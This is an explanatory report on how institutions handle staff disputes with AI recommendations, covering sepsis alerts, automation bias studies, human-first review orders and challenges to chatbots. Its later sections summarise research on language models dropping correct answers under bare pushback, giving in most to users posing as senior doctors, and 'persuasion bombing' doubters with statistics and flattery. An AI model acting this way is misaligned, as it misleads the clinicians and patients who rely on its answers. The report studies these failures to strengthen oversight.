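# Procedures for disputing an AI system's recommendation inside an institution

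## What an institution can do when staff disagree with an AI recommendation

Hospitals, welfare agencies, police forces and online platforms give their staff recommendations from AI systems, such as risk scores, flags on records, suggested diagnoses or proposed actions. These institutions expect staff to consider a recommendation before deciding, but sometimes staff think it is wrong. A dispute is any recorded disagreement with a recommendation. A dispute procedure is the set of rules and powers that determines who may decide against the recommendation, who else looks at the case, and what takes effect in the meantime.

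*AI enters the exam room* (Schellmann, 2026) describes a nurse's dispute over a sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse told Hart to follow protocol and start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the usual volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician overheard the argument, stepped in and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

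The account is Hart's own. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case with Scientific American, but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Hart's account does not establish whether the woman had sepsis. He objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the flag, so the flag may have been right even if the fluids were wrong for her.

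### The routes

A hospital could handle Hart's objection in six ways.

| Route | What it is | In the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The responsible member of staff makes a decision that departs from the recommendation | The physician orders dopamine instead of fluids |
| Escalation | Someone passes the disagreement to a person with more authority or expertise before the decision is final | Hart calls the physician himself |
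| Second read | Another person or system assesses the same case separately | A second clinician examines the woman and forms a separate view |
| Arbitration | A further person or panel decides a case on which two reads differ, or which local rules send to them | A kidney specialist decides between two clinicians |
| Appeal | Someone asks for reconsideration of a decision already made | Hart or the family asks for a review after the fluids have started |
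| Fault report | Someone tells the people who run or supply the system that it went wrong | Hart reports that the alert leads to fluid orders for dialysis patients |

Hart's refusal was not an override, because he had no authority to choose another treatment. The physician had that authority, but became involved only because they were within earshot. If the physician had been elsewhere, the default outcome (what takes effect if nobody objects, or while an objection is pending) would have been to give the fluids. A fault report would not have helped this patient, though it might have helped the next one on dialysis. The AI Incident Database lists the episode publicly as *Incident 1374*.

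Written procedures can offer little guidance for staff who disagree with a recommendation. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) is a two-page instruction sheet for inpatient nurses on an alert that fires on fixed clinical criteria. The nurse notifies the provider, documents the notification and clears the alert. The sheet has no step for a nurse who thinks the alert is wrong. She can tell the provider, but the sheet doesn't instruct her to record her disagreement.

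Staff may also have no way to dispute a recommendation. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a nurse who spends a week looking for someone on staff who can override the AI scheduling system, finds nobody, and works the shift she had asked not to work. She is a fictional composite based on real nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

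### Why "a human decides" settles little

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on government use of AI, covers systems that merely support a human decision, because an algorithm can effectively make a decision that a person formally makes. Institutions often answer worries about AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and Landau and colleagues test that answer with the example of a loan officer. The officer's programme allows loans only to people with credit scores above 580. An automated system gives an applicant a score of 580, so the officer denies the loan. Landau and colleagues conclude that the algorithm effectively made this decision.

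Suppose an officer knows that an applicant's score is based on someone else's unpaid debt. That knowledge can help the applicant only if the officer may set the rule aside or send the file to someone who may. A staff member's ability to help therefore depends on which other decisions they can actually make, and how much difficulty or risk they would face in making them.

Staff and managers may disagree about whether staff can override an AI recommendation. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, received a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong, because she thought the algorithm had not taken her patient's leukaemia into account. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, she said that she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood,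 at some risk of infection to him, and the test came back negative. The medical center said that its protocols are recommended but not required, and that nurses do not face discipline for an override unless it is blatantly against standards of care. Both sides may be sincere, but staff who believe they cannot override a recommendation will mostly follow it, even if their managers think they are free not to.

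The law can require that staff be able to override an AI system. The EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the human overseer "disregard, override or reverse" an output. For remote biometric identification, it also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. These provisions would give the loan officer a system with a working override, but would not by themselves change the lender's rule about 580.

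### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Staff with full authority to disagree with a recommendation may still defer to it too much or too little. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong (an error of commission), or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even where it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have seen the algorithm outperform the human.

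Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, offer a simple way to tell the two apart. Their participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the researchers sorted responses to AI advice that contradicted the participant's first answer:

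| | Advice is correct | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Participant rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

In a sample of university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, participants followed wrong advice in 9% of trials. For a dispute procedure, the most important cases are those in which staff reject the advice, because their objections should succeed only when the advice is wrong. Rejecting correct advice can be as harmful as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner.

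It is less clear how prone trained professionals are to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

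Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report a much smaller figure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI predictions. They put automation bias at about 7%, counting only cases in which wrong AI guidance overturned the same expert's earlier correct judgement. The mammogram result covers every wrong suggestion, including those on images the reader might have misjudged anyway, so the two numbers do not conflict. Time pressure did not make the pathologists' reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

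*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to hope that experts are less prone to automation bias in their own work. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, whereas studies of experts doing something close to their real job found weak evidence or none. The mammogram experiment is evidence against this hope, since its participants were radiologists reading mammograms. However, the AI was simulated and the researchers chose how often it erred, so nobody should apply the experiment's percentages to a working clinic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and an institution has at least some control over the last two.

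### Notice, raise, uphold

Every dispute procedure depends on the same chain of events. Someone must notice that a recommendation is wrong, that person must raise it, and a reviewer must agree. Each step happens only some of the time, so the losses multiply:

**errors caught = wrong recommendations × P(noticed) × P(raised if noticed) × P(upheld if raised)**

In a hypothetical case, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Staff notice 60% of the errors, raise half of those they notice, and persuade the reviewer 70% of the time. The procedure then catches 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21 errors and leaves 79 uncorrected. Staff never noticed 40 of these, noticed 30 but didn't raise them, and raised 9 that the reviewer rejected.

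Perfecting any single step helps less than one might expect:

| Change | Errors caught | Errors left standing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 79 |
| Staff notice every error | 35 | 65 |
| Staff raise every error they notice | 42 | 58 |
| Reviewers uphold every valid dispute | 30 | 70 |

If all three probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 0.97 to catch 90 of the 100 errors. The reviewers' own statistics would show little sign that most errors go uncorrected, because reviewers overturn 70% of the errors that reach them (21 of 30).

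The chain failed at a different point for each nurse. Beebe noticed what she took to be an error but complied. Hart noticed and objected, but the first person with authority over him said no. The chain can also fail before anyone is aware of a problem. In a shared error, the human and the AI are wrong in the same way, so they don't disagree and the case is counted among the 40 that nobody noticed.

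According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), overseers need to have the relevant information, pick it out and interpret it correctly to detect a problem. To act on it, they need authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be workable in the circumstances. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

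Letting staff override recommendations without a reviewer can add more errors than it removes. The third factor drops out, so the number of errors caught rises from 21 to 30, but staff also object to recommendations that are right. If they override 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, and each of those overrides produces a wrong decision, they add 45 errors. A reviewer who rejects nine in ten of the mistaken objections would let through only four or five. Whether review is worth having therefore depends on how often staff are wrong when they disagree, which an institution can find out only if it records disputes and checks how the cases turned out.

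The probabilities also affect one another over time. Nurses whose objections always fail will probably stop making them, and a reviewer with a longer queue may look less carefully at each case. Unlike the other routes, a second read on every case gives another person the chance to notice an error without waiting for the first person to object.

Correcting one decision doesn't change the system that produced the error, and in the example it will go on to make about 100 wrong recommendations in the next 1,000. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiology department that also acts on the system. After a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report for one patient, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital health team and reports the problem to the vendor. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to track the number and nature of challenges, because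 a high rate may point to a flaw that calls for redesign or even withdrawal.

### Staff disputes and challenges by the person affected

Evidence on how well these steps work comes from several fields that rarely cover all of them. Clinical practice provides the most direct evidence on professionals who have their own opinion of a case as well as the AI's recommendation, and a later test sometimes shows who was right, as Beebe's did. The main source of evidence on appeals is content moderation, in which online platforms decide which posts to remove. In these appeals, the decision has already taken effect, and the person objecting is usually the user who posted.

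Much of the theory comes from research on contestability, the property of a decision system that lets people challenge its outputs and have them changed. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) describes work by legal scholars on a right to contest automated decisions and by design researchers on systems that make contesting possible. It also points out that it can be unclear who has to answer a fault report, because many parties may have contributed to one output, from those who collected the data to those who deployed the model.

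Much of this literature concerns people affected by a decision. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a summary of the workshop recommendations by Landau and colleagues, describes contestability as a person's right to know why the government is making a decision and to have an opportunity to challenge it. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process often requires both. A staff member who disputes a recommendation, by contrast, usually sees it before anyone acts on it, may have the file or the patient in front of her, and can sometimes prevent an error. But she is also challenging a system her employer chose, and workplace policy protects her more than due process does.

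The affected person has a stronger personal reason to object than staff do, but often has much less information. The loan officer can question a score of 580 before the refusal goes out, but the applicant has to wait for the letter, and can question the score only if the letter states that a score decided the matter.

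## Recording a human judgement before the AI output is seen

Staff can dispute a recommendation only if their own judgement differs from it, and once they have seen it, nobody can be sure what they would have thought without it. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system both call a mammogram normal, and the patient turns out to have cancer. If the radiologist saw the AI's result first, the hospital cannot tell whether she missed the tumour herself or noticed something and dismissed it because the AI had called the image normal. Missing it herself would be an error she shared with the AI, while dismissing it would be automation bias, which the hospital might have prevented by having her read the image before seeing the AI's result.

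To tell the two apart, the hospital needs a record of the judgement she made before she saw the AI's. Kahn and colleagues could identify automation bias in their aircraft experiment only because participants had answered before they saw the advice. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's recorded first answer already matched the advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or simply agreed with it.

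### Three orders of work

| Order | Steps | What the institution has on record |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI assesses the case. The member of staff opens its finished output, checks it and accepts or changes it. | The AI output and one human decision |
| Both at once | The member of staff opens the case with the AI output beside it and works through the two together. | The AI output and one human decision |
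| Human first | The member of staff assesses the case with the AI output hidden and enters a judgement, which the system saves. The system then reveals the AI output, and the member of staff keeps or changes the judgement. | The AI output, the first judgement and the final decision |

Under the first two orders, a hospital might find that staff departed from 4% of recommendations, but it would not know how many more they would have disagreed with if they had judged the cases without seeing the AI output. The human-first order records those disagreements too, including the ones that disappear when staff see the output and change their minds.

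In some work, people have no opportunity to record a judgement before they see the AI output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a system that makes suggestions while the physician is still questioning the patient, so the physician has no natural pause in which to write down an independent diagnosis. Recording a judgement before a sepsis alert is harder still, because the alert may be the reason anyone looks at the patient.

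### What changes when people answer first

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's is one form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms on online workers who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal. Some answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

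In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing it. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and added a red flag if the score was 60% or above, so findings just below and just above this threshold had similar scores, but only those above it were flagged. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for those who answered first. The flag seems to have influenced both groups, but it had less effect on the group that answered first.

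In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in which 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. They chose images so that the AI would be wrong on about a fifth of them. They randomly assigned participants to see the AI's suggestion before or after making a first diagnosis, and had everyone answer twice so that those who diagnosed first did not benefit merely from a second attempt. When the AI was wrong, both physicians and the public did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first, although their experience otherwise protected them well against wrong advice.

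Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no advantage in answering before seeing the AI's output. They assigned 70 US physicians to use a customised version of GPT-4 on written cases as either a first or a second opinion. Physicians in the second-opinion group wrote their own answers, pasted them into the system and could then revise them. They averaged 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The first-opinion group averaged 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. Its 8.9-percentage-point lead on questions about the final diagnosis and next steps is less likely to be chance. The AI alone averaged 87%, so following it usually helped, and no errors were planted in its output. The trial is therefore weak evidence about which order better exposes wrong recommendations.

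The trial also revealed two practical problems with having the human answer first. First, six of the 43 physicians in the second-opinion group did not follow the procedure in every case, and some gave the AI the case without their own answers. An institution that wants a first judgement on every case therefore needs software that withholds the AI output until staff enter one. Second, the AI copied the physicians. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of first-opinion cases, even though it was instructed to disregard them. The AI has to finish its assessment before it receives the human's answer, or at least keep the two separate, because otherwise the institution will record agreement where there might have been a dispute.

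### The cost in time

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI output took little extra time in both experiments that timed it, even though staff do the whole assessment unaided and then look again. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order. Everett and colleagues recorded 688 seconds per case with the AI second and 631 with the AI first, which was not a statistically significant difference. The difference grew to 92 seconds when they excluded the six physicians who had not followed the procedure.

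A hospital may also lose time if radiologists have to finish their own reading before they see the AI output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI assistance cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds, and this requirement would remove most of that saving. But AI assistance may not save time in the first place. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* found that assistance slowed both of its readers, from a median of 107 to 122 seconds for the junior reader and from 89 to 103 seconds for the senior reader.

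Time pressure makes the choice harder. In an essay-writing experiment, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time did best when they got access to a language model late, while people short of time did best with access from the start. Yet Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists moved their estimates further towards the AI's when they were short of time. Independent judgements may therefore be most useful where staff have the least time to record them, such as in a busy emergency department.

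### Trials with planted wrong advice

Two trials tested how physicians respond to deliberately wrong recommendations from a language model. In the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case, but the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the others scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

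That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If scores on those cases did not change, the physicians must have lost about 28 points on the cases with planted errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. They could do so at any time, so the scores do not distinguish physicians who abandoned a correct diagnosis from those who had not yet reached one when they read the advice.

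The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave physicians a reason to doubt particular recommendations without changing when they saw them. All 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw its benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warning takes little effort and doesn't require a first judgement, but it comes from more AI systems, and if they all make the same mistake, the rating will presumably still be green.

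Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. This counts against physicians having copied the chatbot wholesale, though they could still have followed a wrong suggestion in a few cases without changing the overall pattern.

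### Telling the second reader that the first was an AI

When an institution has an AI assess cases first, it can decide whether to tell staff where the first assessment came from. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists each read all 220 cases as second readers, giving 1,760 double readings when each breast is counted separately.

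The second readers saw boxes that the first reader had drawn around suspicious areas. In a random half of cases the first reader was a commercial AI system, and in the rest it was one of five other radiologists. The researchers also randomised whether the second reader was told if the first reader was the AI or a radiologist. The boxes looked the same either way, and the second reader could accept them, dismiss them or add others before making the final decision.

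Second readers were more willing to correct the AI. Among first reads that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the read came from the AI. Even so, final accuracy was lower with the AI first:

| | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first read | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy of the final decision | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Cancers found by the first reader | 83.6% | 84.3% |
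| Cancers found in the final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Healthy breasts cleared by the first reader | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Healthy breasts cleared in the final decision | 79.5% | 83.6% |

The AI left the second readers with more errors to correct. The researchers had set it to find about as many cancers as the radiologists did, and at that setting it raised false alarms on 28.5% of healthy breasts, compared with the radiologists' 15.5%. Second readers lowered the AI's rate by 8 percentage points, but they would have had to lower it by 12 to match the final rate when a radiologist read first.

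Their extra corrections were mostly of false alarms. The readers improved cancer detection much less after an AI read than after a human one, partly because in 13 readings they dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked. They never dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had marked. Readers who have just dismissed several of the AI's false alarms have some reason to doubt its next mark, even when that mark is on a tumour.

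Knowing the first reader's identity raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. According to the abstract, the increase came from knowing that the first reader was an AI, but according to the results section, it came from knowing the reader's identity, whether AI or not. The percentages appear to be shares of all the readings compared, not of the errors, because counts of 60 and 84 out of 440 reproduce the paper's statistical test. Over the whole study, second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first reads, or 48%. The total of 446 is higher than the averages in the table imply, so the gains from first read to final decision are approximate.

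Disclosure did not noticeably increase the number of wrongful dismissals (seven with it, six without). This result supports telling staff when a read comes from an AI, at least when the AI raises many false alarms and staff know that it does. Sossavi and colleagues had told their second readers how well the AI performed. Cancer was also far more common in the study than in ordinary screening, which may have made everyone more vigilant.

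The second readers did not record their own judgement before seeing the boxes. In 32 readings, neither reader found the cancer, and the study cannot show in how many of these the second reader would have found it without the boxes.

### Does answering first make people stubborn?

People who have committed to an answer may defend it even when the AI is right. In the dog X-ray study, the radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only 5% of those that differed from the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, whether or not the AI was correct. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists were more willing to accept AI triage recommendations that matched their own judgement.

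A low revision rate does not show that committing to an answer first made the radiologists resist the AI, because they might have ignored it anyway. It is better to compare them with colleagues who saw the AI's output from the start. Those colleagues' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for the radiologists who answered first, so committing first reduced agreement by only about two percentage points.

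In other experiments, people were quite willing to change their minds. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tend to prompt a wrong first answer. Those who could try alone before consulting ChatGPT went from 38% correct to 67%, while those who had ChatGPT from the start reached only 49%. They also consulted it about twice as often. However, the first attempt was optional, and ChatGPT's answers were always right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases after seeing the AI's opinion, and made them worse in 8%. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strong initial disagreement, but notes that people often discount advice far from their own view.

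The kind of advice may explain some of the difference. ChatGPT gave the puzzle-solvers an answer they could check, and the physicians received a critique of each diagnosis, but the veterinary radiologists saw only a score and a flag.

Resistance to the AI's output helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right. Fogliato and colleagues reported both effects for findings on which they expected radiologists to agree. When the AI was right, people who answered first were 94% accurate, compared with 96% for those who saw its output immediately. When it was wrong, the figures were 66% and 62%. Taken at face value, answering first lowers accuracy by two percentage points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in this study was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The differences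 are small relative to the uncertainty in a study of 19 people, but they suggest that answering first could slightly reduce accuracy when the AI is accurate and the same person makes the final decision.

Instead of leaving the decision to that person, an institution can send unresolved disagreements to someone else for arbitration. The system would have to pass these cases on automatically rather than rely on staff to ask, because the radiologists who answered first were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

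## Challenging the model directly and asking it to reconsider

A physician who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis can type "Are you sure?" and get an answer in seconds, which a radiologist can't do with a red flag on an X-ray. Users of conversational systems often challenge the model first, before they think of asking a colleague.

The model's reply can mislead her in two ways. The model may abandon a correct answer merely because she objected. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy. The model may also defend a wrong answer so persuasively that she drops a sound objection. Either reply may look much like one from a model that has properly reconsidered the case.

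### What a changed answer is worth

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Someone then challenges every answer without giving a reason, and the model changes 40% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

| | Changed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Wrong at first | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Even if every wrong answer that changes becomes right, only 6 of the 42 changes (one in seven) correct an error, and accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. The 58 answers that the model keeps are only slightly more reliable than the original set, with 54 right (93%, up from 90%). The model is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but right answers are so much more common that most changes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

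Staff don't challenge answers at random, of course. If they challenge only those they have reason to doubt, and half of these are wrong, then 100 challenges correct 30 answers and spoil 20. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule. If a model corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers when challenged and gives up a share *k* of its right ones, a challenge raises accuracy only when

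**share of challenged answers that were right < c / (c + k)**

In the example, the threshold is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 60%. Challenges therefore help only if more than 40% of the answers staff challenge are wrong, and much of the benefit comes from staff's skill in choosing which answers to challenge.

### How often models give way

Lee replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to each answer four small open models gave to multiple-choice questions, and measured how often they gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones. The results depended on how much the model could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3-4B gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy hardly changed. With up to 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose from 66% to about 72%. On a set of science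 questions, it gave up only 3.6% of its right answers and corrected about half of its wrong ones. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason made no measurable difference, at least with short replies.

These results are much more encouraging than the worked example, but they may not carry over to other questions. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that when models give short factual answers, challenging them without giving a reason makes them abandon correct answers, while neither challenging them nor asking again corrects wrong ones. This may be because a model can rework faulty reasoning but can't work out a fact it never learned.

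Clinical tests also give mixed results. *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* asked several older models "Are you sure?" after 40 questions on subjects such as medical ethics and patient safety. OpenAI's o1-preview changed 12 answers, about three in four of the changes were wrong, and its score fell from 90% to 78%. Four other models, including GPT-4o, never changed an answer, so the challenge neither introduced nor corrected any errors.

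*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses, and a simulated patient then pressed a mistaken belief over three turns without adding any symptoms. The models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations, adopting the patient's belief in 23.2% and moving to a third diagnosis in 19.5%.

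Two control conditions in this experiment are closer to what a doubtful member of staff might type. When the patient expressed mild doubt and named no alternative, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. When the patient asked a neutral clarifying question, seven of the nine models changed their diagnosis less often than in any other condition. Even when models had given a diagnosis their highest confidence rating, they dropped it after bare disagreement in 27% to 94% of conversations, depending on the model.

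The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted the patient's suggestion better. When the patient proposed a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, they adopted it in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively. But they changed their leading diagnosis in 29.5% and 41.5%, so they often abandoned their own diagnosis without adopting the patient's. On questions from a medical licensing exam, each lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy.

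Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. Lee's findings suggest that switching it on could help, but Manoranjan and colleagues cite work suggesting that reasoning models may use their reasoning to rationalise a user's false belief.

The users in that experiment were also not clinicians, and clinicians may get more agreement than patients do. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which covers 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, found that models yielded more readily to users presented as physicians or medical students. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reviews a test on medical images in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 46% of its correct answers under pressure and GPT-4.1 reversed 59%. Posing as a senior physician was the most effective form of pressure. Those models are now old, but if the pattern holds, a model will give in most easily to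 a hospital's most senior doctors, whom junior doctors may already be reluctant to contradict.

Repeating a challenge can also change a model's answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that, in three small models, stating a wrong opinion over several rounds flipped more correct answers than stating it once. If a physician keeps arguing until the model agrees, its agreement is very weak evidence that the physician is right.

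### When the model defends its answer

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetoric in GPT-4's replies. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics in its favour. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

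Accounts differ on the number of participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants, which may be the size of a wider experiment that included the 72. More importantly, Walsh does not say how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation because of what GPT-4 wrote, so his account is better evidence of how the model replied than of how much harm its replies did.

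Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The second objection matters more here, because if the investment recommendation was reasonable, defending it was not a fault, and dropping it at the first question would have been sycophantic.

In the sycophancy experiments, the model was mostly told that it was wrong, whereas many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its analysis, which invites a defence. GPT-4's persistence therefore does not necessarily contradict those experiments. The apologies are also compatible with that persistence. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet gave up only about 20% of its right answers. Staff who read only the first line of a reply could easily think that the model had changed its answer.

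*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how strong a model's defence could be. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did.

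The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell the difference. GPT-4's habit of answering doubts with more statistics therefore looks worrying, particularly as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that the consultants had not asked for much of this material.

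Long replies helped Lee's models correct themselves but made Hackenburg's more persuasive. A system could perhaps let the model reason at length and show staff only a short conclusion with its sources, though neither study tested this.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade online volunteers, who were not told whether their partner was human, and measured political attitudes and donations from a £1 bonus. They did not test professionals checking an answer in their own field. A nurse knows she is using a chatbot, and she can look at the patient. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, but a clinical assistant that argues for its own diagnosis may have no such intent to disclose. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence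 of any overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, and considerable variation between settings.

The effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading helps little in a hospital, where the physician may act on the answer within minutes.

### Safer ways to question an answer

Walsh recommends training staff to recognise persuasive tactics and to check facts outside the chat. Checking facts may be the better of the two, since in research cited by Manoranjan and colleagues, warnings about sycophancy changed how people saw an AI but not how much it influenced them.

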